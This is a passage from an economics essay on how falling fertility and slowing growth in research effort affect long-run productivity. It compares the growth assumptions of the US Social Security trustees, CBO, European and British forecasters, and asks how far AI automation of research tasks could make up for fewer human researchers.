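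A rising research share can also make up for a shrinking workforce. If employment fell by 1 percent a year, the share would have to rise from 1.1 percent, today's OECD average, to 3 percent after a century and 8 percent after two centuries to keep the number of researchers constant. Neither share is absurd, but a constant number of researchers would only produce the growth shown in the second row of the table, which is 0.25 percent after a century. If the number of researchers instead kept growing by 3 percent a year, enough to hold the growth of ideas at 1 percent, the share would pass 5 percent in less than 40 years and reach 100 percent in about 113.

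Another common reply is that parents with fewer children spend more on each child's education. Jones answers in a footnote that a constant 16 years of schooling for each generation cannot make skills grow indefinitely, for the reasons he gives against Lucas's model. Lengthening schooling would not make up for a shrinking number of researchers for long either. If another year of school makes a person 5 to 7 percent more productive in research, as it does in ordinary jobs, schooling would have to lengthen by a year every five to seven years to offset a 1 percent annual decline in the number of researchers. After 50 years, researchers would start work seven to ten years later than they do now.

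The reply is much stronger for countries where few people have had a good education. If each generation is a quarter smaller than the last, but the share of graduates rises from 10 to 30 percent over two generations, a country ends up with about 70 percent more graduates per generation than it started with. China has done something similar, and India still could. Better education can postpone the effect of low fertility on research by decades in much of the world, but it can do little for the United States, where schooling has already levelled off.

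Kortum also questions whether the Empty Planet is so bad. At one starting point, the government in Jones's model is indifferent between endless growth and slow extinction. If that seems wrong, he argues, economists should reconsider what they assume people value, and perhaps also their aversion to slow growth. He feels wistful imagining the last million people on earth, but isn't sure he cares if they are "only 2.7 times richer than us". If the population fell by half a percent a year, it would take 1,800 years to reach a million, which is too long for any economic model to be much of a guide.

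### Effects on firms and older workers

Slower population growth also affects the economy in ways that have little to do with the number of researchers, and some of these effects are already measurable. One is a lower start-up rate. Existing firms tend to expand at a fairly steady pace as they age, so when the workforce grows more slowly, fewer additional workers are left for start-ups. Fatih Karahan, Benjamin Pugsley and Ayşegül Şahin attribute roughly two thirds of the decline in the US start-up rate since the late 1970s to slower growth in the supply of workers.

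In *Population Growth and Firm Dynamics*, Michael Peters and Conor Walsh (2021) fit a model of competing firms to US data. When population growth slows in the model, fewer new firms displace established ones, so the average firm becomes larger, industries become more concentrated, and long-run growth falls. At first, though, the level of productivity rises, and people may be better off for some time. Because the model is itself semi-endogenous, its lower long-run growth is largely the same slowdown that Jones describes, and adding the two together in a forecast would count much of it twice.

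Firms may also have less reason to innovate when their markets shrink. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* (Overcoming Bias) that innovation depends on the size of the whole economy, and falls at least in proportion when the economy shrinks. On this view, rising income per person can make up for a falling population for a while. But if the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, income per person must grow by 1 percent a year to keep the economy the same size. In every case in the table with a shrinking population, income per person soon grows much more slowly than that.

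Ageing has a more immediate effect. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and David Powell (2023), in *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth, the Labor Force, and Productivity*, compared US states between 1980 and 2010. Young workers move to booming states, which would make ageing look more harmful than it is, so they used only the ageing they could predict from each state's earlier age structure. A 10 percent increase in the share of people aged 60 or over, say from 20 to 22 percent of the population, lowered output per person by 5.5 percent. A third of the loss came from slower growth in employment and two thirds from slower growth in output per worker. They estimate that ageing reduced annual growth in US output per person by 0.3 percentage points over the period.

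That is as large as Jones's entire long-run growth rate, and it comes on top of any slowdown in the discovery of new ideas. States share almost all of their technology, so comparing them cannot detect such a slowdown. The effect should fade once the age structure stops changing, but with fertility well below replacement that could take many decades.

Comparisons between countries are less gloomy. In *Secular Stagnation?* (2017), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that GDP per person did not grow more slowly in countries that aged faster after 1990, and if anything grew faster. They suspect this is because a shortage of middle-aged workers pushes firms to automate. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), they found that ageing alone accounts for about a third of the differences between countries in the adoption of industrial robots. Germany, Japan and South Korea are far ahead of the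 United States in adoption. Industries that had relied most on middle-aged workers adopted more robots as the population aged.

Both sets of results may be right. An American state that ages faster than its neighbours can buy labour-saving machines, but it is too small to make inventors develop them, whereas Germany and Japan have large machinery industries of their own. The comparison between countries is also less reliable than the one between states, because fast-ageing countries differ from others in many ways besides age. Robots mostly replace manual work in factories, and having more of them does not by itself increase the number of people looking for new ideas.

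Japan shows that a shrinking country can keep up with the frontier while others keep inventing. *The Wealth of Working Nations*, by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and two co-authors, reports that output per working-age adult grew by 31.9 percent in Japan between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the 29.5 percent in the United States. In a talk at the Hoover Institution, Fernández-Villaverde called Japan the usual example of poor economic performance, with total GDP growth of only 0.93 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. That slow growth was mainly due to a shortage of working-age adults. Japan's record fits Jones's theory, but it offers little reassurance about a world in which all the countries that do research are shrinking at once.

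## What growth do official and other long-range projections assume?

Government agencies have been cutting their population forecasts, but they mostly treat productivity as a separate matter. In June 2026 the trustees of Social Security, the US public pension programme, lowered their assumptions about births and immigration for the next 75 years but left growth in output per hour at 1.63 percent a year, the rate they used in 2019.

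The trustees need this number because faster growth makes existing pensions cheaper relative to the wages that pay for them. Contributions rise with wages. A new retiree's first pension also reflects past wage growth, but after that it rises only with prices.

The rest of the federal budget is sensitive to growth too. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that if TFP in private business grew half a percentage point a year faster than Congress's budget analysts project, federal debt after 30 years would be about 136 percent of GDP instead of 175. If slower growth has roughly the same effect in the opposite direction, TFP growth half a point below the projection would push debt above 210 percent.

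### Where the 1.63 percent comes from

The Social Security Administration's actuaries divide the economy into sectors and assume a growth rate of output per hour for each.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Assumed growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Private business outside farming | 75 percent | 2 percent |
| Farming | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Government and nonprofit institutions | 17 percent | 0 |
| Households | 7 percent | same as the whole economy |

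The actuaries assume zero growth in output per hour for government because of how statisticians measure output. Policing has no market price, so statisticians value it in the national accounts at what it costs to provide. An hour of a police officer's work therefore counts as the same output every year, even if police get better at their job. Output per hour in government and nonprofits has risen slightly, mostly because employment shifted towards better-paid work, for example from social assistance to health care. The actuaries do not assume this shift will continue.

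Household output consists almost entirely of the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants in their own homes. It involves hardly any work, so output per hour means little there, and the actuaries let it grow at the overall rate. If g is that rate, then

g = 0.76 × 2.00 + 0.07 × g, so g = 1.52 / 0.93 = 1.63 percent

The projection therefore depends on the assumed 2 percent growth for business. The actuaries start from the growth of output per hour in nonfarm business over the six business cycles between 1969 and 2019, which averaged 1.88 percent a year. They raise this to 2 percent because growth averaged 2.03 percent from 1959 to 2024, the longest period with good data. In the last complete cycle, from 2007 to 2019, it averaged only 1.49 percent.

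They use such long periods because growth has alternated between the fast and slow spells that Fernald also describes. In the latest slow spell, from 2005 to 2024, output per hour in the whole economy grew by 1.36 percent a year. A forecaster who assumed the latest growth rate would continue would have been badly wrong each time the pace changed.

The trustees also publish an optimistic case of 1.93 percent and a pessimistic one of 1.33 percent. After 65 years, output per hour would be 3.5 times its starting level in the optimistic case and 2.4 times in the pessimistic one, compared with 2.9 times at 1.63 percent. Even the pessimistic case assumes no further slowdown, because 1.33 percent is almost exactly the growth rate of the past two decades.

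### Which past gains do the actuaries leave out?

The actuaries add up separate productivity growth rates for each sector instead of directly using the average for the whole economy, because part of that average came from people leaving farms. Between 1974 and 2024, farming's share of all hours worked fell from 3.7 to 1.4 percent. This raised national productivity, since a farm worker produces less than half as much as the average worker. The actuaries point out that the share cannot fall by another 2.3 percentage points because only 1.4 are left.

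Jones makes the same kind of argument about schooling, employment and research intensity. The actuaries attribute the schooling argument to Gordon and Jorgenson, and they list slower progress in education among the foreseeable changes that should modify the historical trend. But that adjustment is hard to find in their arithmetic, which starts at 1.88 percent and ends at 2.00. Fernald and Jones attribute 0.4 percentage points of past growth in output per hour to human capital. Subtracting those 0.4 points would lower the assumption for the whole economy from 1.63 percent to about 1.2 percent.

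The actuaries give reasons not to put too much weight on the slow growth after 2007. Research by Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements suggests that credit booms draw workers into less productive industries, and that the damage lasts for years after the crash. This may explain a decade of slow growth without being a reason to expect slow growth for the next 75 years. In response to Gordon's view that innovation has slowed, the actuaries cite Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that productivity may look weak just before it improves, because firms first have to spend years on equipment, training and reorganisation when a new technology has uses across the whole economy.

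AI is the actuaries' main example, but they do not add anything to their growth assumption for it. They reason that a temporary boost from AI would help return productivity growth from its recent slow pace to the long-run average. The 1.63 percent assumption is therefore less neutral about AI than it looks. Growth since 2005 has been 0.27 points lower, so something has to raise it, and AI is the possible source that the actuaries discuss at most length. Growth has already been somewhat faster since the pandemic. The Social Security Administration estimates that output per hour rose by 1.80 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, although six years that include a pandemic are limited evidence.

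### The 2026 population revision

In the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), the long-run total fertility rate drops from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman. The rate had fallen from 2.12 in 2007 to an estimated 1.59 in 2025. The trustees also cite lower immigration from countries with higher birth rates, such as Mexico, more effective contraception, and surveys in which women expect to have fewer children. (The latest survey exaggerates the change, because people could answer it online for the first time, and those who did so expected fewer children than those who spoke to an interviewer.)

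The new assumption still requires the fertility rate to recover partly, from 1.59 to 1.75 by 2050. The actuaries think some women in their early twenties may only be postponing births. The Congressional Budget Office expects no recovery and projects a rate of 1.53 from 2035 on, while the Census Bureau's 2023 projections show it falling to 1.55 by 2100.

The trustees also now expect 570,000 people a year to enter or remain in the country unlawfully, down from 720,000, but they did not change their assumption for lawful permanent immigration. Together, the demographic changes worsen the programme's 75-year balance by 0.44 percent of taxable wages. Most of this comes from the lower birth rate, which will leave fewer workers to pay for each pensioner.

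In a semi-endogenous model, fewer births would also mean fewer researchers and, in time, fewer ideas. A rough calculation shows how much this second effect would add:

- From the mid-2030s, births per woman are about 8 percent lower than in the 2025 report. A generation later there are also fewer mothers, so by 2100 the American workforce is perhaps a tenth smaller than it would have been.
- If the share of workers in research is the same as before, the number of American researchers is a tenth smaller too.
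- The United States pays for a little over a quarter of the world's research, so world research effort is less than 3 percent smaller.
- With a γ of one third, income per person is eventually about 0.9 percent lower.

Spread over about 70 years, that is about 0.01 percentage points a year, enough to lower the growth rate from 1.63 percent to 1.62. The actual effect by 2100 would be smaller, because ideas take time to accumulate. People who don't immigrate may also do research elsewhere, and the trustees lowered their projection for a category of immigration that probably includes few researchers. Even if every country that does research had the same fall in births, growth would be only about 0.05 percentage points lower.

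So even if the trustees fully accepted semi-endogenous theory, this one revision would give them no reason to change their productivity assumption. But they would have reason to question the number they started with, because their averages come mainly from a period when the American labour force was growing quickly, by about 1.4 percent a year between 1969 and 2019. The trustees now expect it to grow by 0.1 percent a year between 2035 and 2100.

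New ideas depend more on the number of researchers worldwide than on the size of the American labour force. The next table shows how fast output per hour would grow on average between 2032 and 2100 if ideas were the only remaining source of growth. The middle column starts from Jones's estimate that ideas have contributed 1.0 percentage point a year and uses a β of 3. The last column starts from the 1.6 points in Fernald and Jones's accounting, which implies a β of about 2.6.

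| Yearly growth of world research effort | Ideas start at 1.0 percent | Ideas start at 1.6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.6 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 3 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 4.2 percent | 1.2 percent | 1.6 percent |

Only the last number in the table matches the trustees' assumption. To reach it, research effort must keep growing by 4.2 percent a year, as it did in the advanced economies between 1950 and 2007. At that rate, it would increase more than 16-fold between 2032 and 2100. If research effort grows by 3 percent a year or less, every result is below even the trustees' pessimistic case. Human researchers alone are very unlikely to supply a 16-fold increase while populations stop growing.

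The trustees group the assumptions in their other two cases by their effect on the pension fund, so pairing higher fertility with faster productivity growth doesn't mean they link the two. Their optimistic case combines a fertility rate of 2.10 with productivity growth of 1.93 percent, and their pessimistic case combines a fertility rate of 1.40 with growth of 1.33 percent. The optimistic case also assumes that life expectancy rises more slowly, which helps the fund but has nothing to do with ideas.

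### How the Congressional Budget Office builds its projection

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gets a lower number by projecting the components of growth separately. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025) describes a model of the type Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, in which output depends on labour, capital and TFP. The model does not explain where TFP comes from. CBO bases its projection of long-run growth on a weighted average of the past 25 years, then adjusts for the effects of policies and economic changes that differ greatly from those in that period.

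Some of these adjustments follow the same logic as semi-endogenous theory. When immigration rose sharply in the early 2020s, CBO added a small "innovation effect" to TFP because it expected more workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The effect builds up slowly over ten years. In 2025 CBO applied the same reasoning in reverse to a House tax and spending bill whose immigration provisions would reduce the number of such workers. It also expects tax breaks for private research to raise TFP, since firms learn from each other's discoveries.

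CBO lowers its TFP forecast because a law will keep some scientists out of the country, so it accepts that the number of scientists affects TFP. But it applies this idea only to departures from the recent past. American research employment grew by 2 to 3 percent a year for most of the period in the 25-year average. If that growth ended gradually, without a new law, the average would still reflect the earlier growth for decades unless CBO's economists made a separate adjustment. The average also includes gains from education, because CBO counts changes in workers' schooling and experience as part of TFP.

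Dynan and colleagues report that CBO expects TFP in private nonfarm businesses to grow by an average of 1.1 percent a year over the next 30 years. These businesses produce about three quarters of GDP, so this adds roughly 0.8 points a year to growth in output per hour across the economy. Firms also install more equipment in response, and with capital earning a third of income, this raises the total to 0.8 / (2/3), or about 1.2 percent a year. CBO's own March 2025 projection for 2035–2055 was similar, at 1.32 percent.

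Its projection for the next ten years is higher. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel 2026) projects that potential output per worker will grow by 1.6 percent a year in 2026–2030 and 1.4 percent in 2031–2036. Potential output is what the economy could produce without overheating, so these figures leave out booms and recessions. Both rates are above the 1.3 percent of 2008–2025 but well below the 2.0 percent of 1991–2001. The labour force adds only 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in total GDP, a quarter of what it added between 1950 and 1973.

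CBO forecasts a slowdown in productivity, but not because of a shortage of researchers. Its *The Long-Term Budget Outlook*, published in March 2025, attributes part of the slowdown to government borrowing. When the government borrows more, less of the country's savings is available to pay for factories and machines, so workers have less equipment than they otherwise would.

The 0.3-point gap between CBO and the trustees arises because the trustees project output per hour as a whole, which keeps the past contributions of capital and education in the forecast. CBO's method at least allows capital's contribution to shrink. The length of their averages does not explain the gap, because output per hour in the whole economy grew by 1.66 percent a year between 1999 and 2024, so a simple 25-year average would nearly match the trustees' number. After 20 years, output per hour would be 6 percent higher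 on the trustees' assumption than on CBO's, and the difference would keep widening.

### CBO's allowance for AI

In February 2026, CBO added 0.1 percentage points to its forecast of annual TFP growth in private business until 2036 to account for AI. Dynan and colleagues' estimates for faster TFP growth suggest that this would make GDP about 1 percent larger by the end of that period. CBO has not published the figure it assumes for later years.

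The allowance is small partly because it leaves out later, more capable systems and the possibility that AI will speed up research. Quartz quotes CBO as attributing the gain to the wide adoption of generative AI applications "currently in production", meaning products that companies could already buy. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) notes that the forecast takes no account of economic developments after 3 December 2025, so it could not reflect anything AI companies released in 2026.

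Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015 and is one of Dynan's co-authors, told Columbia Gorge News that he would include a bigger boost from AI if he were writing the forecast. CBO has some reason to be careful, because Congress uses its projections to decide what the country can afford, and a large allowance for AI would make deficits look harmless before any extra revenue arrived. But CBO could publish a low central estimate and also show how the budget would look under a higher one, as it already does for TFP growth in general.

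The White House is much more optimistic. In 2025 its budget office projected that output per hour would grow 2.41 percent in 2035. AEI, a conservative think tank, compares the administration's forecast of 3.0 percent annual GDP growth with CBO's 1.8 percent. If the labour force grows as slowly as CBO expects, nearly all of that difference would have to come from productivity.

### European, British and international projections

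The European Commission's Ageing Report compares the cost of pensions, health care and education across the European Union every three years. The 2024 edition assumes that TFP growth in every member country will eventually settle at 0.8 percent a year, down from 1.0 percent in the 2021 edition. Poorer members grow faster while they catch up. Labour receives about 65 percent of income in these calculations, so output per hour grows by 0.8 / 0.65, or about 1.2 percent a year in the long run.

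The cut followed years of weak European productivity growth. In the model, population ageing lowers total GDP by reducing the number of workers, but it does not affect the 0.8 percent assumption. The Commission's figure is fairly close to what someone who accepts semi-endogenous growth theory might choose for the next few decades, although the Commission chose it for an entirely different reason.

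In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility assumed long-run growth in output per hour of 1.5 percent a year in its September 2024 report on fiscal risks. In November 2025 it lowered its forecast for productivity growth at the end of the decade from 1.3 to 1.0 percent. To reach the long-run rate of 1.5 percent, productivity growth would therefore have to rise again after 2030. The American trustees likewise expect growth to return to an earlier, higher average.

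OECD economists try to explain differences between countries instead of assuming a growth rate for each one. In their long-run scenarios, a country moves towards a level of efficiency that depends on its institutions and policies, and it grows quickly while it is far from that level. In the 2021 edition, growth in the combined GDP of the OECD and G20 countries falls from about 3 percent a year to 1.5 percent in 2060. Most of this slowdown happens in large emerging economies, as they get closer to the frontier and their populations age. It would happen even if frontier technology kept improving at the same rate, so it doesn't support the idea that frontier growth will slow.

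### Forecasts made for climate research

Economists who study climate change need growth forecasts to 2100 or beyond, because a richer world emits more but can also afford more protection. They usually care more about the range of possible outcomes than about the central estimate.

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus, 2018) compared a survey of experts on economic growth with a statistical forecast based on slow movements in past growth rates. Its median estimate for growth in world income per person between 2010 and 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the chance is about two in three that growth will average between 1.0 and 3.2 percent a year. The average person in 2100 would be 2.4 times as rich as in 2010 at the lower rate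 and 17 times as rich at the higher rate.

The median includes poor countries that are catching up, so it is not a forecast of frontier growth, and the width of the range is more relevant here. The trustees' optimistic and pessimistic cases are 0.6 points apart, while the experts' two-in-three range spans 2.2 points. Part of the experts' uncertainty concerns how fast poor countries will catch up, but CBO's ranges for the United States are wide too. CBO estimates about a two-in-three chance that GDP growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036.

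In 2022, Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson published a statistical model of income per person, based on data from 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. It uses no theory about ideas. The model separates a growth path that all countries share from each country's distance to that path, which may take a century or more to close. They use it to simulate thousands of possible futures. Forecasting many countries together gives a narrower range of outcomes than forecasting each one alone, but the range is still very wide after a hundred years.

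Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, used these simulations to estimate the damage from carbon emissions up to 2300. Its researchers asked a panel of economists how fast the frontier would grow and gave more weight to the simulated futures that agreed with the panel's answers. Unlike a purely statistical model, the panel could consider factors missing from the historical data, such as falling birth rates or AI.

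World population and research effort both grew throughout the period from 1900 to 2017. A model fitted to those years therefore has no data on what happens to economic growth when either stops growing, so a median close to the historical average is little evidence against Jones. The wide range is perhaps more useful, because it leaves room for growth well below 1 percent without relying on any theory.

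### The projections compared

The table shows the projections as growth in output per hour for the whole economy. S&P Global and Moody's Analytics, two private forecasting firms, publish figures only for business outside farming (2.04 and 2.13 percent), so the table uses the trustees' sector weights to convert them to the whole economy. The last column shows how output per hour would change if the same rate lasted for 50 years. The table omits the OECD scenarios and the climate forecasts because they project total GDP or world income per person.

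| Projection | Period | Growth per year | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House budget office | 2035 | 2.4 percent | 3.3 times |
| Moody's Analytics | 2036–2056 | 1.7 percent | 2.4 times |
| S&P Global | 2035–2055 | 1.7 percent | 2.3 times |
| Social Security Administration | 2032–2100 | 1.63 percent | 2.2 times |
| Office for Budget Responsibility (UK) | long run | 1.5 percent | 2.1 times |
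| CBO | 2035–2055 | 1.32 percent | 1.9 times |
| European Commission | long run | 1.2 percent | 1.8 times |
| Jones's model, research growing by 1 to 3 percent a year | 2032–2100 | 0.7 to 1.0 percent | 1.4 to 1.6 times |

The British and European figures are for economies that are not always at the frontier, so they could in principle be higher than the American ones. They are lower than the trustees' figure because productivity has grown slowly in Europe in recent years.

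### Is the historical average a good guess?

An agency that projects growth from a long average does not need to know why productivity grows. Such averages are stable, and anyone can check them. Jones's long-run rate of 0.3 percent depends on a γ that economists cannot measure well, and on research shares that are still rising. A pension agency that adopted his rate might have to revise it whenever a new study of research productivity appeared, and each revision would change the programme's apparent deficit. A panel of outside experts that reviewed the trustees' assumptions in 2019 recommended a slightly lower rate, 1.55 percent instead of 1.63.

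The average also includes growth from inventions that nobody foresaw. A forecaster in 1960 who listed the known sources of growth and subtracted those about to run out would have left out the microprocessor and the internet. A forecast that subtracts exhausted sources without allowing for unknown new ones is biased downwards, and the slowdown forecasts are open to this criticism.

But this defence works better for technology than for the other parts of the average. It is reasonable to expect inventions that nobody can name yet, but the average also includes gains from longer schooling and from women taking paid jobs, which are much less likely to happen again. The actuaries accept this reasoning for the movement of workers off farms, and it applies equally to schooling, which rose over the same decades.

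Extending the average past growth rate also involves an assumption about new technology when research effort is changing. If growth stayed steady while research effort grew several-fold, projecting the same growth assumes either that research effort will keep expanding or that ideas will become easier to find. An agency could expect AI to expand research effort without more human researchers, but its central forecast would then depend on AI, whereas CBO adds only a small amount for AI.

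Unless AI contributes substantially, CBO's 1.3 percent and the Commission's 1.2 percent are easier to defend than the trustees' 1.63 percent. Both are close to what remains of the trustees' figure after subtracting past gains from education, and both still assume that new ideas will arrive at about the old rate. The trustees could show what is at stake without adopting Jones's theory by publishing a case in which the labour force grows as slowly as they expect and output per hour grows by 1 percent a year, alongside their pessimistic case, which only repeats the last twenty years.

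## What would it take for AI to make up for missing researchers?

Research effort must grow by 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 1 percent a year. It must grow by 6 percent for ideas to grow by 2 percent, which would also replace the other sources of past growth. If the number of human researchers stops growing, machines have to supply the whole increase. The amount of machine research needed depends on how easily machines can replace people.

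### When machines replace researchers easily

Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation treats production as a list of tasks. People do a task until somebody invents a machine for it, and from then on machines do it. Jones applies the model to research. Effective research E then combines machine research M with the number of human researchers H:

E = M^m × H^(1−m)

Here m is the share of research tasks that machines do. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. If machines do a tenth of the tasks and machine research doubles every year, effective research grows by a factor of 2^0.1 = 1.07, or 7 percent a year, even if the number of people never changes. That is more than the required 6 percent, but growth in ideas would respond slowly. By Jones's formula, if ideas start out growing by 1 percent a year, their growth rate would take 17 years to get halfway to its new long-run level of 2.3 percent.

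The table shows how fast machine research must grow each year when machines do a larger share of the tasks.

| Share of tasks done by machines | Ideas grow 1 percent, number of people constant | Ideas grow 2 percent, number of people constant | Ideas grow 1 percent, number of people falls 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 34 percent | 79 percent | 47 percent |
| 30 percent | 10 percent | 21 percent | 13 percent |
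| 50 percent | 6 percent | 12 percent | 7 percent |

Computing capacity is growing faster than any of these rates. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents on all the chips sold so far grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but expects this growth to slow. Only part of this capacity is used for research, and spending on chips cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Once spending levels off, machine research can grow only as fast as chips and software improve. If machines do a tenth of the research tasks, improvement at the Moore's Law rate of 35 percent a year is about enough to keep ideas growing by 1 percent a year, but not by 2 percent.

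The past 50 years don't fit the formula well. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the published version of his 2026 paper, Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. If computers had done a tenth of research tasks throughout, this alone would have raised effective research more than sixfold, but growth did not speed up. Growth might have slowed without computers, as Jones concedes, but that would mean ideas have been getting harder to find even faster than you would infer from the number of researchers. Or the formula may exaggerate what machines can add while people still do most of the work.

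### When the remaining human tasks set the pace

Under Cobb-Douglas, research can grow without limit even if machines do only a tenth of the tasks and a fixed number of people do the rest. It is more natural to assume that tasks are complements, so that a shortage of one holds back the others. For example, having only one biologist would limit what a laboratory could do with a million gene sequencers.

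In Zeira's model, automation raises both the growth rate and capital's share of income. Yet both were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century, even as machines took over one task after another. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones corrected this in 2019 by assuming that tasks are complements. Automated work then becomes cheap and takes a shrinking share of spending, as farming and manufacturing have done. Workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, which are essential and hard to improve.

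A parameter ε (epsilon), the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case and 0 if nothing can make up for a missing task. Suppose machines do a share m of research tasks so cheaply and well that those tasks never hold anybody up, and researchers spend all their time on the others. Then

E = H × (1 / (1 − m))^(1 / (1 − ε))

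If machines take over half the tasks, effective research doubles when ε is 0 and rises 2.7-fold when ε is 0.3. Kwa uses the same reasoning in a post about productivity at the AI company Anthropic. If programmers spend half their time on non-coding work that nothing can replace, even instant coding can at most double their output.

Doubling research effort once raises the level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate. To keep ideas growing at a steady rate, machines must keep taking over tasks that researchers still do. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, effective research grows by x / (1 − ε) a year. With an ε of 0.3, research growth of 3 percent a year requires machines to take over 2.1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and growth of 6 percent requires 4.2 percent.

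The past rate of automation was not far from this. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. In the computer industry the rate was about 4 percent.

If research followed the average for private business, machines have already been adding about 2.4 percent a year to effective research. This is in addition to the 3 percent in Jones's accounting, which counts only people. On these figures, effective research had to grow 5.4 percent a year for ideas to grow by 1 percent, and machines would have to supply all 5.4 percent once the number of researchers stopped growing. To do that, they would have to take over 3.8 percent of researchers' remaining tasks every year, more than twice the past average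 and nearly as fast as in the computer industry.

This calculation depends on rough estimates of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each period, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines in private business improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the difference shrinks to 0.1 points.

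The value of ε matters just as much. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if AI did all the work that people can do on a computer, about a third of GDP by cost, with unlimited productivity. GDP would rise by 18 percent if ε is 0.3, 50 percent if it is 0.5 and 238 percent if it is 0.75. This calculation leaves out any other work the displaced workers might do, so the gain could be larger. Unlimited productivity in software alone, which is 2 percent of GDP, would raise GDP by at most 2 percent if ε is 0.5 or less.

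Most of the evidence favours a low ε. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and Growiec and colleagues also found that researchers and their equipment complement each other. But these estimates describe machines that could do a fixed set of things. A system that keeps learning new tasks would not change ε, but it could raise x a great deal. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has automation arriving too late. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks.

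### Can machine research sustain itself?

Machine research has so far grown at a rate fixed from outside. In reality, somebody has to pay for the machines, and new ideas make them better and cheaper, so research can produce the means for more research. Suppose machines do all of it. Let f be the percentage by which machine research increases when productivity rises by 1 percent, and let h be the growth of machine research from every other source. If doubling research doubles progress, ideas grow steadily at the rate g when h + fg = βg, which gives

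g = h / (β − f)

What happens then depends on whether f is larger than β:

- If f is below β, the feedback speeds up growth but cannot sustain it. Growth fades when h is zero.
- If f equals β, growth stays constant even when h is zero.
- If f is above β, growth accelerates.

For the economy as a whole, f looks too small. In Jones's version of the model, people still make all the goods and companies spend a constant share of output on research machines. A 1 percent larger stock of ideas raises both output and the number of machines by 1 percent, so f is 1, while β is about 3. Switching to machines might give a large one-time boost. But if the population is constant and ideas start out growing by 1 percent a year, their growth still falls to 0.33 percent after a century, compared with 0.25 percent for a constant number of human researchers.

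Computer chips are a much more favourable field, with a β of about 0.2. In the Cobb-Douglas case, machines would need to do only a fifth of the tasks in chip research for progress to sustain itself with a constant number of people, provided the machines improved as fast as the chips inside them. If they did more than a fifth, progress would accelerate. This applies to a single industry Jones's general result that growth explodes once the automated share of research tasks reaches β. But chip factories are expensive and transistors cannot shrink for ever, so β may not stay at 0.2.

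In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model whether fast progress in computing can speed up growth in the rest of the economy. The model has two kinds of feedback: discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and only 5 percent of research elsewhere. Within six years this leads to a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Explosive growth may therefore need little automation outside software, but the result requires software research to remain as productive as recent trends suggest.

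The case for acceleration is stronger if machines also make the goods. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in a 2023 review that labour is the main input an economy cannot build more of. If robots could do every job, including building robots, twice as many robots would produce twice the output, which could be used to double the number of robots again. New ideas would make each doubling faster than the last, so growth would accelerate even with a β of 3. Jones adds that if there is a best possible technology, the economy would reach it and then grow only by accumulating machines. Trammell and Korinek also conclude in a survey that automating all production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not be.

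Jones and Tonetti combine this feedback with complementary tasks. They summarise its strength in a number Φ (phi), which depends on β, on how fast machines improve as ideas accumulate, and on capital's share of income. In their main case, machines eventually do almost every task but never quite all of them. If Φ is below 1, income per person grows in the long run at the rate

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even in a constant population. Φ is 0.95 if machines throughout the economy improve as they have in private business since 1950, and 2.06 if they improve as they have in the computer industry.

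Jones and Tonetti assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year forever. If population growth, n, is zero instead, a Φ of 0.95 gives a long-run growth rate of zero. AI would then delay the slowdown, probably for a very long time because Φ is so close to 1, but not prevent it. This conclusion would reverse if capital's share of income settled at 38 percent instead of 36 and nothing else changed, because Φ would then be just above 1. The share was 42 percent in 2023.

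Growth could not explode if a few tasks always required people. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks but could never do the other 5 percent, output would rise 3.6-fold, given an elasticity of substitution between tasks (ε) of 0.3. Growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

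### What if research takes time?

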